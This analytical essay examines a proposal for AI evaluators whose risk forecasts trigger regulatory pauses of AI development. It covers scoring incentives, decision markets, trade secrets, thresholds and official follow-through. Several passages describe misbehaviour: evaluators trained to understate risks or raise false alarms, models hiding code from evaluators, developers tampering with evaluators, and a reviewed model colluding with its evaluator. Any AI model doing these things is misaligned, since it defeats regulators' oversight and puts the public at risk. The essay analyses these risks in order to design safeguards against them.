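Suppose the threshold for a pause is 2%, and the builders reward an evaluator with 1 minus its Brier score. If a pause makes the question void, the reward is zero. When the true risk is 3% and the evaluator reports 3%, the regulator pauses development and the evaluator gets nothing. If it reports 1.9%, development continues and its expected reward is 0.97. Training on this reward would therefore push the evaluator to understate serious risks.

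The builders might instead penalize the evaluator by its Brier score and assign no penalty to void questions. An honest forecast of a 1.5% risk would then receive an average penalty of 0.015, while a forecast of 2.1% would cause a pause, which voids the question, and receive no penalty. Training would now push the evaluator toward false alarms.

A reward of 0.9804 for every void question would correct both distortions if one evaluator's forecast decided the matter, because an honest evaluator would expect to earn that much at a risk of exactly 2%. But forecasts of 3% and 30% would then earn the same reward, so the training would not improve the accuracy of forecasts of serious risks.

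### Honest forecasts and random decisions

The same problem arises in decision markets, where experts bet on the outcome of each option and a decision maker then picks the most promising one. Bets on the other options are void. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two software developers. The market's estimate of the chance of finishing a project on time is 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%.

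The expert earns money only for improving the forecast for the developer the manager hires. If the expert honestly raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager still hires B and the expert earns nothing. The expert does better by also pushing B's forecast below 70%. The manager then hires A, the expert is paid for correcting A's forecast, and the company gets the developer who is less likely to finish on time.

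Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty the single best strategy only if the decision maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, including the one that looks worst. If the manager is certain not to hire B, nobody will see how B would have done, so an expert's pay can't depend on whether the forecast for B was right.

If the decision maker chooses partly at random, it can correct the incentive by dividing each score by the probability of choosing the option that was taken. Suppose a regulator let development continue after 5% of alarms, chosen by lottery. The evaluators' scores in those cases would count 20 times as much as normal, which exactly offsets their rarity. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the scores would count 1,000 times as much, and one outcome could outweigh everything else an evaluator had forecast.

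I can't see a regulator accepting such a lottery for catastrophes.

If the evaluators gave a release a 10% chance of leading to a million deaths, letting 5% of such releases go ahead would cause an average of 5,000 deaths per alarm (0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000,000). Chen and colleagues admit that even a manager who might deliberately hire the slower developer is "simply not credible". A lottery would be easier to defend for small decisions, such as whether a minor model update needs two more weeks of testing. It would show how often alarms about minor updates are false, though the rate could be quite different for alarms about catastrophes.

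Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest avoiding the lottery by scoring experts on a proxy that the decision maker observes whatever the decision is. Abaluck already wants human audits during a pause. If the regulator also audited companies in some months without an alarm, it could score the evaluators on how well they predicted the auditors' findings. But if auditors regularly miss a certain kind of danger, evaluators trained to predict the audits will learn to miss it too.

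*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes another solution, in which forecasters report at the same time without seeing one another's forecasts. None of them then knows what the decision will be, and under certain technical conditions this uncertainty can replace the lottery. Abaluck's evaluators would forecast independently, so this might work for them, but evaluators with similar models and identical records could probably guess one another's forecasts.

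The simplest solution is to run the evaluators for a year or two before their forecasts can trigger regulation. Development would continue whatever they forecast, so most of the forecasts' conditions would be met and people could score the high forecasts as well as the low ones. However, companies would have little reason to hide anything from the evaluators while the forecasts had no consequences, so the evaluators might become less accurate once the trigger took effect.

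### Hidden information and trade secrets

Abaluck proposes to deal with companies that hide information mainly by punishing them. Deliberate concealment could lead to large fines, the loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges. Auditors would regularly check that the records are complete. These measures would probably deter a company from deleting files, but they would do less to stop researchers from discussing an alarming result in person and never writing it down.

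AI models might also hide code from the evaluators. Abaluck doubts that anyone can prevent this entirely, and wants evaluators to allow for it in their forecasts. That would raise the forecast for every company, including those whose models hide nothing, unless the evaluators had some evidence of which models were hiding code.

Outside reviewers currently get less access than Abaluck wants evaluators to have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. But they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. An evaluator that read all the code would learn the architecture. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that companies haven't fully delivered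 the employee-like access they promised, because even well-meaning ones have intellectual property to protect.

Companies have some reason to worry, because if an evaluator built on Claude could send OpenAI's code to Anthropic, Anthropic could copy OpenAI's methods. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators on secure computers with no outgoing network connection, and release only the probabilities and a sealed explanation for the regulator. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, companies have similar fears about human reviewers, and one measure under discussion would bar reviewers from working inside two companies at once. One advantage of AI evaluators is that the agency can delete their memory after each review.

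The probabilities could still reveal a company's progress. If its forecast rose from 1% to 6% in a week, rivals and investors might guess that it had made a breakthrough. The regulator could keep the dashboard private, but then outside researchers couldn't check the forecasts.

### Evaluators built by the companies they judge

The best evaluators would probably run on models made by the regulated companies. A company could train its model to judge the company's research leniently, or a model under review might offer an evaluator something in return for a misleading forecast. Abaluck proposes using models from several developers, not telling the companies which ones the agency chose, and triggering an immediate alert if a model under review communicates with an evaluator. The proposal also keeps other safeguards, such as monitoring models' written reasoning.

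Hiding the choice would be hard because few companies make models good enough for the job. The agency could exclude each company's model from reviews of that company, but this would leave the decision to models built by its rivals, who would benefit from a pause.

Whether a pause is triggered also depends on how the agency combines the forecasts. Suppose the threshold is 2%, four evaluators give 2.4%, and a fifth, which its developer has tampered with, gives 0%. The average is 1.92%, which would not trigger a pause, but the median is 2.4%, which would. The median would protect against one tampered evaluator out of five, but not against three that shared the same flaw.

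The AI Futures Project proposes a similar system with human assessors, in which several outside organizations would estimate each company's risk and the government would take a weighted average. It warns that companies would put pressure on these assessors, and that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it disliked. Automated evaluators would somewhat reduce the danger of such punishment, because the agency could run the same software on every company and keep a record of each run. But officials would still choose the models, the instructions and the threshold.

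### Where to set the threshold

Abaluck leaves the exact threshold to later work, saying only that a risk of human extinction above 10% within a year would require a regulator to act immediately. If the risk is constant, 10% a year is about 0.9% a month. The AI Futures Project's example limit is 1% a month for each company, so three companies at that limit would create a total risk of about 30% a year, three times Abaluck's 10%. The AI Futures Project calls its own figure "enormously high", but thinks even that limit might be extremely difficult to meet.

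A stricter threshold means longer pauses, and their length depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research, with inputs based on the AI Futures Project's estimates. Without protection, the most advanced model in the scenario would exceed a monthly risk limit of roughly 1% by a factor of 57, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

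In the same scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator can allow at most 12 months of delay before a foreign rival catches up. The company can stay within both the risk limit and the delay limit only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its real productivity. At half the assumed productivity, the safety work alone would take about 34 months, so the regulator would have to accept either more risk or a longer delay.

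The model also shows a possible flaw in the rule for ending a pause. If a paused company used all its computing power to serve customers, it would learn nothing new about safety, so the forecast risk of resuming would stay the same. The pause would then never end unless the audit showed the alarm was false. A law based on Abaluck's proposal would therefore have to ensure that safety research continued during the pause.

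### Whether officials would act

Telling the Future argues that the main challenge may now be using forecasts rather than making them accurate. Decision makers have trouble deciding what to do with a probability alone. They also need to know why the event is likely, what would make it less likely, and how the alternatives compare.

Abaluck's trigger avoids part of this difficulty by deciding the response in advance. But an official could still grant an exemption, and a legislature could suspend the law. In the false-alarm example, false alarms outnumber correct ones by more than five to one, and each pause costs $10 billion. After several pauses with no sign of danger, the company would argue that the system doesn't work. The official couldn't show that the pauses had prevented anything, and might not be allowed to publish the evaluators' reasons because they contain trade secrets.

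Officials might find it easier to act if an alarm first led to a quick audit, and to a pause only if the auditors agreed. Suppose the auditors confirm 80% of the correct alarms and reject 90% of the false ones. Of the 585 alarms, 72 correct ones and about 50 false ones would lead to a pause, so 59% of pauses would be justified instead of 15%. A pause would occur about every seven years. However, the auditors would wrongly dismiss 18 of the 90 correct alarms, and development would continue during the audit. The audit would also give officials reasons to act, which Telling the Future considers as necessary as the probability.

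AI forecasters could help compare the alternatives too. After an alarm about GPT-7, an official could ask them how far the risk would fall if OpenAI checked its customers' identities, or if it delayed the release by three months. A human panel would need weeks to compare a dozen such options. But these are causal forecasts, and AI forecasters have no real track record with those.

The proposals now before American officials mostly rely on other triggers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists Amodei's suggestions for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent tests that could lead the government to block a model, and the 60- to 90-day waiting period. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. A mandatory risk assessment could include an AI-generated forecast that has no automatic consequences. Officials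 could then compare the forecast with the independent test results before deciding whether to block the model.
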